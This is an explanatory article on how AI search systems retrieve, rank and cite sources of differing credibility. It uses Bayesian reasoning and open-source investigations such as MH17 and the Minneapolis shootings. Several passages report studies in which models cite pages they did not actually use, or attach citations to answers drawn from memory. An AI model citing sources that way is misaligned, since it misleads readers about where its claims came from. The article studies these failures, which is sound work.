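# How search-enabled language models weigh pseudonymous, citizen and institutional sources

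## Where source judgments enter an AI search answer

A search-enabled language model fetches web pages while it answers a question and bases its answer partly on them. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok do this when their search function is on. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model cover events more recent than its training data, but the documents disagree, and their authors range from government agencies to unknown people using pseudonyms. Credibility weighting is the degree to which a source's identity and record change what a model treats as true, selects or cites.

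Several components of an AI search system weigh sources, and much of this weighting happens before the model reads any text. Suppose a fuel depot in a port burns overnight, and in the morning a user asks whether a drone hit it. Five accounts of the fire are online. The port authority blames a faulty pump. A newspaper quotes an unnamed dock worker who heard an engine overhead. A volunteer has matched a video of the fire to a street corner and argues from the camera angle that something fell from above. A pseudonymous poster who has identified weapon fragments for years shares a photograph of what may be a wing. Someone on an anonymous forum accuses the depot's owner of insurance fraud.

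### Queries and indexes

Search-enabled models rarely send the user's words to the search engine unchanged. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a question about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, which becomes the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025"; stored memories about the user may also shape the query. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers to as many as 80 questions, asking most of them 20 times. GPT-5.4 in its Thinking setting made almost twelve queries per answer on average. A quarter of the queries in the first round of searching, and more than half in later rounds, contained the operator "site:", which limits a search to one website. A query limited to the port authority's website excludes the other four accounts. The language of a query can also exclude sources,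 though less visibly. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of runs on GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster setting, searched only in English, which would probably leave out a local witness writing in the local language.

The model's training also influences its search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about American home internet through OpenAI's developer interface. The model included a company's name in its queries in 67% of cases if it had named that company when answering without search, and in 11% if it had not. The figures may not apply to news, because the questions were commercial and the model, GPT-5.4 nano, was small. The mechanism plausibly carries over, since a model that associates port fires with a certain agency can search for that agency by name. Some products skip query rewriting. In one mode documented by Microsoft, the model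 passes the user's question straight to the search tool and builds on the top-ranked results, which leaves most of the weighting to the search engine.

The index, the stock of pages that a search can return, limits what an answer can cite. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 links that ChatGPT had cited and found that its searches had returned all of them. Several parties decide what the index holds. Site owners admit or refuse the crawler (the program that collects pages), publishers put up paywalls, and AI companies sign licences. In 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* named the Associated Press, Reuters, Condé Nast and News Corp among its publishing partners and said that the product drew on material they supplied directly, as well as outside search providers. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, tried the product at its launch and got links to the New York Post, Reuters and Vogue,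 all partners or titles owned by partners.

More recent evidence points to a weaker role for licences. Search Engine Journal reports on an analysis of 1,249 ChatGPT answers from July 2026 by Resoneo, a French consultancy. For free accounts, most results came from OpenAI's index, which stored pages from licensed and unlicensed outlets in the same format, at the same length and equally fresh. For paid accounts in thinking mode, about three quarters of the results came from scraping Google. Two people asking about the depot may therefore get answers based on different sets of pages. Resoneo did not test whether a licence makes citation more likely.

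These arrangements also change without notice. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe how the discussion site Reddit almost disappeared from ChatGPT's citations within a week in August 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Developers who build their own products on the search tool can list up to 100 domains to allow or block, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows the World Health Organization and two American health agencies and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That filter is sensible for drug dosages, but a similar one on the depot question would remove the volunteer's video analysis along with the forum rumour.

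### Ranking, reading and disagreement

After the search returns candidate pages, a separate ranking model usually orders them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as scoring pages for relevance and credibility. OpenAI discloses only that ranking depends on factors "designed to help users find reliable, relevant information". Chen and Koudas measured how much the order matters in their replay, where ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. The match between a page's text and the query explained little of the order, and the remaining signals are unknown.

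Some of the advantage of a high rank comes from position rather than quality. Chen and Koudas also showed models the same eight sources in rotating order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the next step, context assembly, which bundles the selected passages with their source, web address and date for the language model to read. The author's identity reaches the model at this step, if the page states it. Resoneo found that OpenAI's index stores only about 200 characters of a page, usually the headline and the opening words. A reasoning model can open the full page, but if it doesn't, it receives "port authority blames pump" without receiving an argument from camera angles. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that in GPT-5.5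 Instant, 17% of the snippets from cited pages ran to 500 characters or more, against 2% of those from uncited pages. This is a correlation, and long snippets may come from pages that are better in other ways.

When a model writes an answer from the sources it has retrieved, it brings preferences among sources from its training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source labels. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain sources, and telling them to ignore the label had little effect. Chen and Koudas, by contrast, found that publishers' names hardly changed a model's ranking of products. These results can both be right, because Khan and colleagues asked which news story met higher journalistic standards, and an outlet's name is an obvious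 clue to that. The name is much less informative about which internet provider to choose.

Training also gives a model facts that may contradict the page it retrieves. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested small open models by replacing a correct value in the retrieved passages, often a date, with a false one and asking the question again. Depending on the model, 1% to 16% of the clear answers kept the original value, which must have come from memory. The rest gave the false one. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the page's value and its own, and added that the source looked wrong. Smaller models almost never did this.

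Finally, the developer's instructions can shape the answer. *CITECHOICE* (2026) includes a prompt, written in the style of a commercial product, that tells the model to answer only from the supplied pages and to cite every factual sentence. Rules like these govern the form of an answer but leave the choice between sources to the model's training. Other instructions rank sources explicitly. A sample research prompt in OpenAI's documentation tells the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations and regulators, which places institutions above other sources. Readers of the answer may never see such an instruction.

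### Retrieved, used and cited

A page is retrieved if the search returned it, used if it changed the answer, and cited if the answer links to it. A retrieved page may go unused, a used page may go uncited, and an answer may cite a page that didn't change it.

The gap between retrieval and citation is the easiest to measure. In Jiang and colleagues' traces, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited 6.5 pages. Products also label the two differently, and counting both as "citations" mixes sources the model found with sources it cited. OpenAI gives developers a list of all the addresses the model consulted, separate from the citations. According to xAI's documentation, when links in the text are switched off, the remaining annotations list sources encountered during the search.

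It is harder to establish whether the model used a page. *ProvenAI* (2026) tests this directly by removing one page from the model's input and checking whether the answer or its citations change. The test fails when two pages carry the same fact, because removing either one changes nothing, even if the model drew on both. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) measures use less directly, scoring how closely an answer matches a cited page's wording and how prominently it refers to the page. News pages, which AI search products select often, averaged 0.07 on this scale, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedia pages. Similar wording does not prove that the model took its words from that page, but the difference suggests that counting links overstates what news contributes.

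A model can cite a source it did not use, because it can write a sentence first and then attach whichever passage fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this post-rationalisation and put it at up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls on a 7-billion-parameter model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved like this about one time in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one time in eleven on a third, and 3% of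 the time on web pages. The test is a little harsh, since the altered passage does contain a fragment of the claim, but the original article was still available to cite. Three search agents trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Abbas and colleagues also found that, in the four larger models they tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers given from memory carried a citation. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports the sentence did no better than chance at detecting these cases. Detecting them is even harder outside the laboratory, because the cited page and the model's memory usually agree. The page then supports the sentence even though the model didn't take the sentence from it. The models in this experiment, like those of Khan and Bhuyan, are small and open. Wallat and colleagues tested only one large commercial model, the 104-billion-parameter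 Command R+, in 2024, so their figure of up to 57% is weak evidence about current products.

Some links don't support the claims they accompany. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 models. The links nearly always worked, and in the leading models they mostly led to relevant pages, but the share of claims that the linked page supported ranged from 24% to 77%. The best of the 14, Claude Opus 4.5, has since had several successors. Sources can also influence an answer without being linked. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted mentions of a brand had no cited page that named it.

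A list of citations also reflects only one run of the search, and results vary between runs. Of all the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question over 20 runs, 44% turned up in just one run. If the answer about the depot links to the port authority's statement, that shows the search returned the statement, but not that the model gave it more weight than the volunteer's analysis or even saw the analysis.

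### Kinds of source

An institutional source is an organisation that takes public responsibility for what it publishes, such as a government agency, court, newspaper or scientific journal. A citizen source is a person or volunteer group that reports or investigates outside any such organisation. A pseudonymous source writes under a lasting invented name, so it can build a track record even though nobody knows who the person is. An anonymous source has no lasting name to which a track record could be attached.

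"Institutional" and "citizen" describe who is responsible for a claim, while "pseudonymous" and "anonymous" describe what name, if any, is attached to it. It is therefore normal for a source to fit one term from each pair. The statistician William Gosset, an expert, published his test for small samples in an institutional journal in 1908 under the pseudonym "Student", because his employer, the Guinness brewery, restricted what its staff could publish. The newspaper in the depot story is institutional, but its evidence comes from one worker whom readers cannot identify, so they have to rely on the paper's judgment of that worker.

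Government agencies and news organisations also post on social media, but models do not always recognise them there. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the small model GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its usual name but in 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues also point out that an impostor may gain trust by choosing a name that resembles a respected one.

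### Four judgments that are easy to confuse

A source's reliability is how often its claims of a given kind prove right, so it can differ from one kind of claim to another. A port authority may be very reliable on shipping schedules and much less so on its own negligence. A pseudonymous account may have a strong record of identifying weapon fragments, but that record doesn't support its claims about insurance fraud.

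How plausible a claim is does not depend on who makes it. A drone strike on a fuel depot is an ordinary event in a country at war and a surprising one elsewhere, so the same photograph of a strike should be more convincing when the country is at war. A reliable source can report something implausible and be right, so doubting one claim is a poor reason to rate the source as less reliable overall.

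Two reports are independent if neither copied the other and they have no common origin. If six more newspapers repeat the dock worker's story, a search tool may return seven articles, but the model cannot tell from that number that they all trace back to one person.

A platform's reputation describes the site rather than the person posting, so judging "Reddit" or "X" as a whole treats the fire service's account the same as a prankster's. Liu and colleagues stress that repeated citation of a domain does not make it trustworthy, and newcomers could post fairly easily on most of the often-cited publishing platforms they tested. A site can also keep its reputation after it stops being updated. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, had apparently not updated an article between late April and August 2026, while other AI products continued to cite it.

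Confusing these judgments leads to two opposite errors. A model can leave out an outsider's correct claim, for instance by dismissing the volunteer's analysis because it appeared on a platform with a poor reputation. It can also repeat an outsider's false claim, such as the accusation of fraud, because many posts contain it. Admitting only institutional sources prevents most errors of the second type, but it causes the first whenever the port authority is wrong and the volunteer is right. The first type is also harder to detect. A repeated falsehood appears in the answer, often with a link beside it, but a correct page that no query fetched is not cited, so an audit that starts from the citations will miss it.

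## How much weight a report deserves

A model that drops a volunteer's correct analysis gives it too little weight, and a model that repeats a forum rumour gives it too much. Probability theory defines the right amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same report if the claim were false.

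Suppose that before anyone has given an account of the fire, the chance that a drone hit the depot is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The pseudonymous poster who identifies weapon fragments would report a strike with probability 0.6 if there was one and 0.05 if there wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 12. The poster's report of a strike therefore raises the odds to 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. If the volunteer with the camera angles is equally reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently, the second report multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the volunteer only copied the poster, the probability stays at 57%.

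The prior probability of an event matters as much as the source reporting it. The poster's report alone raises the probability of a drone strike to 92% where drones cause half of all depot fires, but to only about 1% where they cause one in a thousand.

A source's admirers tend to underestimate how much its false reports matter. If the poster blames drones for one ordinary fire in five instead of one in twenty, the ratio drops to 3 and the probability to 25%. An account that calls every explosion a drone strike never misses one, but its reports have a ratio of 1, so they provide no evidence. Reports from respectable sources can be almost as uninformative. If a port authority blames a pump after 90% of pump failures, but also after 70% of drone strikes because a strike would embarrass it, its reports have a ratio of only 1.3 in favour of a pump failure.

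Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a real source, but we can still use the rule to identify some errors without exact values. For example, a model is wrong to become more confident when it finds a seventh copy of the same story.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved the point about copies in general form. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower always agrees and so adds nothing. A follower who agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. So a small group of reliable, independent sources can outweigh a much larger group that takes its opinions from one leader.

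In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this proof is not true in general and that the proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copy can carry weight, for example, because people choose whom to copy. Suppose a newspaper's editors look at the poster's photographs before republishing, and republish half of the true reports and a quarter of the false ones. Republication then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of a strike from 57% to 73%. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because this newspaper agrees more often when the claim is true. A model therefore has to consider what checking took place between the original and the copy. An automatic feed that republishes everything does no checking.

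### Putting a name to a face

It is harder for a crowd to identify a person from a picture than to establish what happened. Suppose volunteers compare a blurred image of an arsonist with 100,000 faces on social media, and one innocent person in 10,000 looks like a match. About ten innocent people will match. If the culprit is also among the 100,000 and matches, each match has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is among them, that falls to about 1 in 21.

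The match is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but each person in the pool starts with only a one in 100,000 chance of being guilty, so a person who matches is still probably innocent. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the matching person has a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent because one stranger in 10,000 would match.

More volunteers make this worse, since they search more faces and find more false matches. A reader or a model that retrieves the post gets two similar photographs and none of the failed comparisons. A thousand comments agreeing on the resemblance don't help, because all the commenters are looking at the same two pictures. Reddit users who compared photographs after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 named an innocent student. Evidence of a different kind would help. An independent report with a likelihood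 ratio of 12 that puts the matching person at the port that night would raise the probability from one in eleven, but only to about 55%.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long rated a source separately from the information it reports. In the Admiralty code, also called the NATO code, a letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. An improbable report from a completely reliable source is graded A5.

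In practice, people don't keep the two grades separate. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to turn the grades into probabilities. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent. The captains' estimates for a report from a "not usually reliable" source ranged from about 15% to 70%, so the same grade could mean quite different things to different officers. In an earlier Army exercise that Samet describes, B2 made up 74% of grades, which suggests officers used it as a default.

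When the letter rating the source conflicted with the number rating the report, the captains mostly followed the number. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source about a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source a 38% chance. Following the number is sensible if the confirmation is independent, but the label "confirmed by other sources" doesn't require that. Samet raised the case of several sources that confirm one another's highly improbable story.

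The captains also tended to treat an unknown source as a bad one. When they saw only the letter F, for an unknown source, those who linked the two scales thought the information was twice as likely to be graded doubtful or improbable as confirmed or probable. A model makes the same mistake if it treats a new pseudonymous account as unreliable only because the account has no record.

A source's reliability grade also differs from the likelihood ratio of its report. The Army manual behind Samet's study bases reliability on how often a source's past reports proved true, which depends on how difficult the claims were. Suppose 90% of a harbour office's announcements that a ship will arrive on time prove right, but 80% of ships arrive on time anyway. An announcement then raises the odds of an on-time arrival from 4:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A pseudonymous poster who identifies weapon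 types from fragments may be right only half the time. But if each type accounts for one case in a hundred, the poster's identification raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:1, a ratio of 99, so it is much stronger evidence despite the poster's worse record.

### Estimating reliability by computer

When many sources make claims about the same facts, software can estimate each source's reliability without a human grader, which computer scientists call truth discovery. The algorithm first gives every source equal weight and treats the most common answer to each question as true. It then gives more weight to sources that agreed with those answers, recounts the votes, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. Copying can ruin the procedure because a false answer that many sites copy wins the vote, and the sites that copied it then look accurate.

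Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, detect copying from shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the truth because there is only one, but they rarely make the same error because many are possible. With the settings from the paper's main test, each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each shared false value multiplies them by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by five. A source that certainly copies from one other source still gets a fifth of a vote, because it may have supplied some of its values itself.

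That test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. Dong and colleagues compared the results with the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the right list of authors for 71 of them. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79, detecting copying between stores raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. Allowing for similar spellings added two more. A store's size and popularity were poor guides to its accuracy. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

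Weighting sources by accuracy can do worse than simple voting if it ignores copying, as Dong and colleagues found in a simulation where four fifths of the sources were copiers. In their simulated attacks, a thousand sources that copied everything from one liar failed to overturn a single true value. But four sources were enough to overturn one when the leader was right about everything else and the others copied it only 80% of the time, filling in the rest at random. Planting five false values this way took more than 700 sources. An attacker with a good record can therefore get one false claim accepted, which is a reason to require more than a good record when a claim is important.

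These methods need many overlapping claims, and a fresh news event offers few. *VERA* (Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues) notes that very few observers can report at first in a crisis, and that no single truth-discovery method suits every setting on the open web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false story on the web. Shared errors reveal copying only once the truth is known, which is too late for people reading on the first day. Until then, a model has to look for a common origin in the articles themselves, such as the same unnamed dock worker or cropped photograph.

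### What philosophers say about testimony

Most readers of the depot story know little about pumps or drones. Goldman asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert makes, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, motives to mislead, and past records. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion already gives a hearer some reason to believe it. Goldman answers that this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other.

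Motives are often the easiest of these to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check them because a claim that only an expert can assess today can become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens.

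The strongest objection is that novices seldom have this evidence when they need it. Goldman concedes that a juror can't go out and research the expert witnesses, and that an expert who debates smoothly may just be well coached. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, questioning whether assessing experts' reliability solves the novice's problem at all. A search-enabled model has an advantage over a juror because it can look up old predictions in seconds. It can also avoid part of the problem, because some open-source evidence requires little trust. For example, anyone with a map can check whether the volunteer's video shows the right street corner. The objection still applies to private tips, where only the person can be checked.

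Bovens and Hartmann use the same probability calculus to study witnesses who are only partly reliable. An initially less plausible story can end up more credible than a plausible one when several independent witnesses tell it, an effect they discuss in *Testimony* (2003) as "too odd not to be true". Suppose each witness to the fire has a 50% chance of knowing which tank burned first, and otherwise guesses. If there are two tanks, one witness's answer is 75% likely to be right, and an answer two witnesses agree on is 90% likely to be right. If there are a hundred tanks, one witness's answer is only about 50% likely to be right, but an answer two agree on is 99% likely to be right, because two guessers would almost never pick the same tank. A model that rejects every surprising claim from outsiders would therefore lose some of its best evidence.

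The calculation assumes that witnesses who don't know the answer guess independently. Online they are more likely to repeat what they have just read, and people who coordinate a lie will choose the same tank on purpose. If the two accounts have a common origin, the probability stays at about 50%. Each report must also be some evidence on its own. In the simple case of independent witnesses, any number of reports with a ratio of 1 still multiply to 1. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses theorems that many philosophers take to show that agreement between reports adds nothing unless each one supports the claim separately, and argues that the theorems have limits.

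Another argument is that relying on institutions silences people who deserve a hearing. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. This wrongs the speaker and keeps the hearer from learning something true. Goldman mentions a related concern among feminist epistemologists, that a field which excludes some viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or see its significance. In the depot case, a model that gives every outsider a ratio of 1 cannot learn from the volunteer's analysis, whatever it contains. It may then count five newspapers as five separate reports even though they all rely on the port authority, which is an interested party.

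Defenders of institutions can reply that giving a source low weight is not prejudice when the weight reflects how often such sources are wrong. People can sue a newspaper, and many newspapers publish corrections, so newspapers have something to lose by publishing false reports. Someone posting anonymously risks little and can open a hundred accounts. This is a good reason to start an unknown account at a lower weight, but not to keep it there once the account has built up a record or shown evidence that others can check.

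### What a pseudonym changes

A pseudonym raises both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. True reports become more likely because a dock worker who would lose a job for contradicting the port authority can speak safely. False reports also become more likely because a liar risks less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worker would report a cover-up under a real name with probability 0.05 if it happened and 0.005 if it didn't. Under a pseudonym, those probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio falls from 10 to 5, so each report is weaker evidence, but a real cover-up is ten times as likely to be reported. A model that accepts only named witnesses therefore gets more reliable reports but far fewer of them.

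A writer who keeps using the same pseudonym also has a reputation to lose. An anonymous forum poster has none, so the weight their post deserves depends entirely on the evidence in it. The newspaper's unnamed dock worker falls in between, because the editors risk the paper's reputation by publishing the story.

A long-standing pseudonym can still have a misleading track record. Someone could open 32 accounts, use each to post a different combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions, and delete all but the one that got every answer right. Goldman notes that lucky guesses are much less likely when a question has very many possible answers, so a record of identifying weapon types from fragments is harder to fake than a record of predicting whether ceasefires will hold. Owners can also sell or lose control of an account, and its new holder then takes over a record that someone else built.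 Because one person can run several pseudonyms, agreement between two of them is weaker corroboration than agreement between two people known to be different.

### The cost of error

Bayes' rule determines how strongly to believe a claim. Whether to state it also depends on the harm an error would do. If stating a false claim does harm L and leaving out a true one does harm M, it is better to state the claim when the odds that it is true are greater than L divided by M.

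For the drone strike, the two harms may be roughly equal. The threshold is then 50%, and at 57% a model can reasonably say that a strike is somewhat more likely than not and explain why. The harms are less equal when a model names the person who started a fire. An innocent person who is falsely accused can lose a job or be put in danger, and a later correction won't reach everyone who saw the name. Leaving out a correct name usually does the reader little harm, since the volunteers can still pass it to the police. If the harm of a wrong name is 99 times as great, the threshold is 99%. Starting from the face match that was right one time in eleven, a model would need three further independent reports, each with a ratio of 12, to reach that threshold. Two would raise the probability to only about 94%.

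Hedging can keep a claim about an event accurate, but it does less to protect a person accused of a crime. "Possibly a drone" leaves a reader properly uncertain, while "possibly" in front of a person's name still links that person to the crime. Attribution has the same weakness, because "Users on a forum accuse this man" may accurately describe the forum and still spread the accusation.

A high threshold also shields guilty people, including powerful ones whom only outsiders are willing to name. In some cases silence does serious harm too, for example when a suspect is still at large and armed. M is then much larger, which lowers the threshold but doesn't change the probability that the name is right. The same calculation applies to official sources, since police also name the wrong person sometimes. Their statement may justify a higher probability, but a mistake by them does the accused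 at least as much harm.

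## Checking the track record of open-source investigators and volunteer crowds

A good track record can justify giving a pseudonymous or citizen source more weight, but someone has to compile that record. They first list all the source's claims of a given kind, including the forgotten ones. They then look for whatever later settled each claim, such as a court ruling, an official inquiry or new footage. Finally, they count the failures and, separately, the claims that nobody ever checked.

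Unchecked claims limit how precisely a track record can measure a source's accuracy. If a source made N claims, of which later evidence confirmed C and left U open, its accuracy lies between C/N and (C + U)/N. Suppose the poster who identifies weapon fragments has published 40 identifications, of which 12 proved right, 2 proved wrong and 26 remain open. The poster's accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, although counting only the resolved identifications gives 86% (12 of 14).

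### The launcher that shot down flight MH17

Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators founded in 2014, became known for investigating the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A missile hit the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denied any involvement. Local people had posted photographs and videos of a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft missile launcher. Bellingcat gathered these, worked out where each was taken by matching roads and buildings to satellite images, and compared the vehicle's markings and damage with those of launchers filmed in a Russian convoy the month before. It concluded that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. According to larongeNOW's *Probe*, a 2018 news report, Bellingcat published its findings in 2016.

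In May 2018 the Joint Investigation Team, a Dutch-led group of police and prosecutors from several countries, named the same brigade, as Meduza reported in *International investigators confirm what Bellingcat already discovered* (2018). According to the Dutch police, the launcher seen in Ukraine shared 15 specific features with one that had travelled in a convoy from Kursk between 23 and 25 June 2014.

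Matching a vehicle is more reliable than matching a face because there are far fewer candidates. Suppose one wrong launcher in 10,000 would match by chance, the rate used earlier for faces. If the right launcher is among 500, the search will produce 0.05 false matches on average, and a match has about a 95% chance of being right. At the same rate, a search of 100,000 faces produced ten false matches.

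The official team studied footage of the same convoy, so its agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The District Court of The Hague provided a stronger check in November 2022, when it examined the pictures of the launcher in Ukraine, which Russia's defenders had called fakes, and found them authentic. The court sentenced three separatist leaders to life in prison and acquitted a fourth defendant.

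Bellingcat also linked two Russian officers to the MH17 case, and those claims remain unverified. One was a colonel general, according to Coda Story, and the other a senior military intelligence officer, as RFE/RL reported in *Bellingcat links high-ranking Russian GRU officer to downing of MH17*. Neither man was a defendant in the Dutch trial. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service wrote in *JIT MH17* (2023) that investigators had learned much about various people involved, but that the evidence was not concrete enough for new prosecutions. Bellingcat's success with the launcher adds little support for these claims, because identifying the person behind a code name is different from matching a vehicle.

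Bellingcat drew serious criticism for a 2015 investigation that concluded Russia's defence ministry had released doctored satellite pictures. The conclusion rested partly on error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression within an image. The image-forensics specialist Jens Kriese told *Der Spiegel* that this amounted to reading tea leaves. A year later, American arms-control researchers using different software also found signs of alteration in the pictures. The conclusion may well be right even though the method was poor, so a careful record would list the two separately.

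### Video reconstructions in Minneapolis

Courts took eight years to test the MH17 pictures, and more recent cases are still unsettled. On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said she had tried to kill officers with the vehicle and called it domestic terrorism. President Trump said she had run the agent over. Within about a day, visual investigations by Bellingcat and the New York Times contradicted the official account, as Gizmodo noted in *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026), an article mainly about a false AI-made image of the agent's face.

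The Times synchronized several videos so that viewers could see the same moment from different angles. In one distant, grainy clip the agent seems to go under the car, but other angles show a gap between his legs and the vehicle. The agent's own phone video, released two days after the shooting, includes a thud and a lurch towards the sky that many viewers took for an impact. In a television interview transcribed in GoTranscript's *NYT Video Sync Reframes Moments Before Renee Good Shooting*, a Times reporter explained that the phone lurched because the agent's hand, which was holding it, had landed on the front of the car while he stayed on his feet. The reporter also acknowledged that the wheels had pointed at the agent for a split second during a three-point turn, and that the team could not establish the path of each bullet.

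Other analyses agree on the main point and differ on details. A frame-by-frame study in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The ICE agent in Minneapolis was not in the vehicle's path* (2026) found that the car moved toward the agent, but that he got out of the way and fired at least two of his three shots from the side. The Daily Herald repeats the first part of this finding and credits it to the Washington Post, so a model that retrieved both articles could easily count one analysis twice. Reuters concluded that the agent fired his first shot as the car moved past him, and saw what appeared to be contact between the car and the agent. A 3D reconstruction by Index, a non-profit group in Paris, was partly inconclusive.

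Critics could raise specific objections because the Times showed its evidence. HotAir's *NY TImes Takes Another Try at Analyzing the Shooting Video* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, objected that the Times had conceded in its first video that the agent seemed to be struck and then argued only that he was not "run over". The complaint about the wording was fair, and the second analysis was more precise about where his hand and legs were. An experienced video analyst warned in Quillette's *When Narrative Outpaces Evidence* (2026) that people had treated each early clip as decisive when none showed the whole event.

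The dispute is easier to assess as separate claims. The footage shows that the car did not run the agent over. It is less certain whether the car touched more than his hand. Whether the shooting was a crime also depends on the law and on what the agent could reasonably believe, which footage cannot settle. *Metro Surge shootings* (Wermus, 2026) reports that state prosecutors did not receive withheld federal evidence until July 2026. The investigations were still open on 1 October, according to *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026).

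The killing of Alex Pretti later in January gave a clearer test. Homeland Security said that he had approached Border Patrol officers with a handgun. PolitiFact lists six organisations, including Reuters, the Times and Bellingcat, whose analyses show him holding a phone. They used much of the same bystander footage, so their agreement shows that the footage is easy to interpret, but it would not protect against a fake clip. A preliminary internal government review later gave better confirmation. Bellingcat had written that two agents were visibly firing, in posts quoted by The Daily Beast's *Multiple Videos Undercut DHS Account of VA Nurse's Killing in Minneapolis*. According to Lubin's *Two federal agents in Minneapolis shot at Alex Pretti*, the review also found that two agents had fired, and it did not mention Pretti brandishing a weapon.

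### Sedition Hunters

Bellingcat and the Times employ trained staff. The Sedition Hunters are a much looser group of volunteers who formed on Twitter after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 to identify the people who took part. They combined images of each suspect into a poster, gave the suspect a nickname as a hashtag and asked whether anyone knew them. On the posters, they told readers to send names to the FBI and not to publish them. Volunteers tracked suspects in shared spreadsheets and mapped more than 8,000 videos in chronological order.

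In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) collected a year of English-language tweets with the group's hashtag, 321,662 tweets from 65,282 users. They used software to group the tweets by topic, and appeals for information about suspects dominated. They also mapped who retweeted and mentioned whom. About 92% of the tweets were retweets, and most users in the retweet network were connected to only one other account. The main account never retweeted anyone, while about 30,000 users retweeted it. Anyone who measured agreement by the number of posts would therefore be counting copies from a handful of accounts.

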